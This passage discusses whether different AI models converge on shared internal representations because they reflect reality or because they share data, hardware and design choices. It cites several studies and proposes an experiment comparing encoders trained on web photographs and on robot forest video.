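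The idea that models estimate the same thing with different amounts of noise has some support beyond the images themselves. In language models, Bangachev and colleagues found that agreement was lower for rare words than for common ones, with a shortfall roughly proportional to one over the square root of a word's frequency. The error in an average shrinks in the same way as the sample grows. In vision, the dimensions that recur in the most models tend to be the ones people can interpret, and models with more of these dimensions better predict human judgments and monkeys' brain activity. Biological and artificial systems may have arrived at similar features because objects have parts, colours and categories that are useful to distinguish.

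Others give more weight to what the systems share besides the world they represent. Koepke and colleagues think models trained on overlapping internet data should be expected to agree on broad categories. They compare vision and language models to animals whose senses give them different, partly overlapping worlds. Huh and colleagues themselves acknowledge that researchers often design AI to resemble human reasoning, and that popular hardware favours certain designs. Both could make networks more alike without bringing them closer to reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the worry that measured alignment may partly reflect spurious correlations. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but rejects the Platonic explanation as unmotivated. It objects that Huh and colleagues' underlying reality is a probability distribution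 over events, not a representation that others could come to resemble.

The same criticism applies to z in Bangachev and colleagues' model. They assume that one list of attributes is correct for every encoder, and their experiments show that the model fits the data fairly well. But many of the same results would also fit a list of attributes common to popular web photographs, or one that reflects how people choose and label those photographs.

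The two views lead to different predictions about encoders trained on different visual data. Suppose researchers trained one encoder on ordinary web photographs and another on video from a robot that moves through forests, with no captions or human selection. If features mainly reflect the world, both encoders should learn features for edges, surfaces, depth and perhaps animals, and their agreement on the kinds of scenes that appear in both datasets should grow with training. If features mainly reflect shared data and methods, agreement should drop sharply once those differ, even on these shared kinds of scenes. It seems most likely that basic visual features would survive the change, while features such as one for the Brazilian flag would depend on what people photograph and write about.
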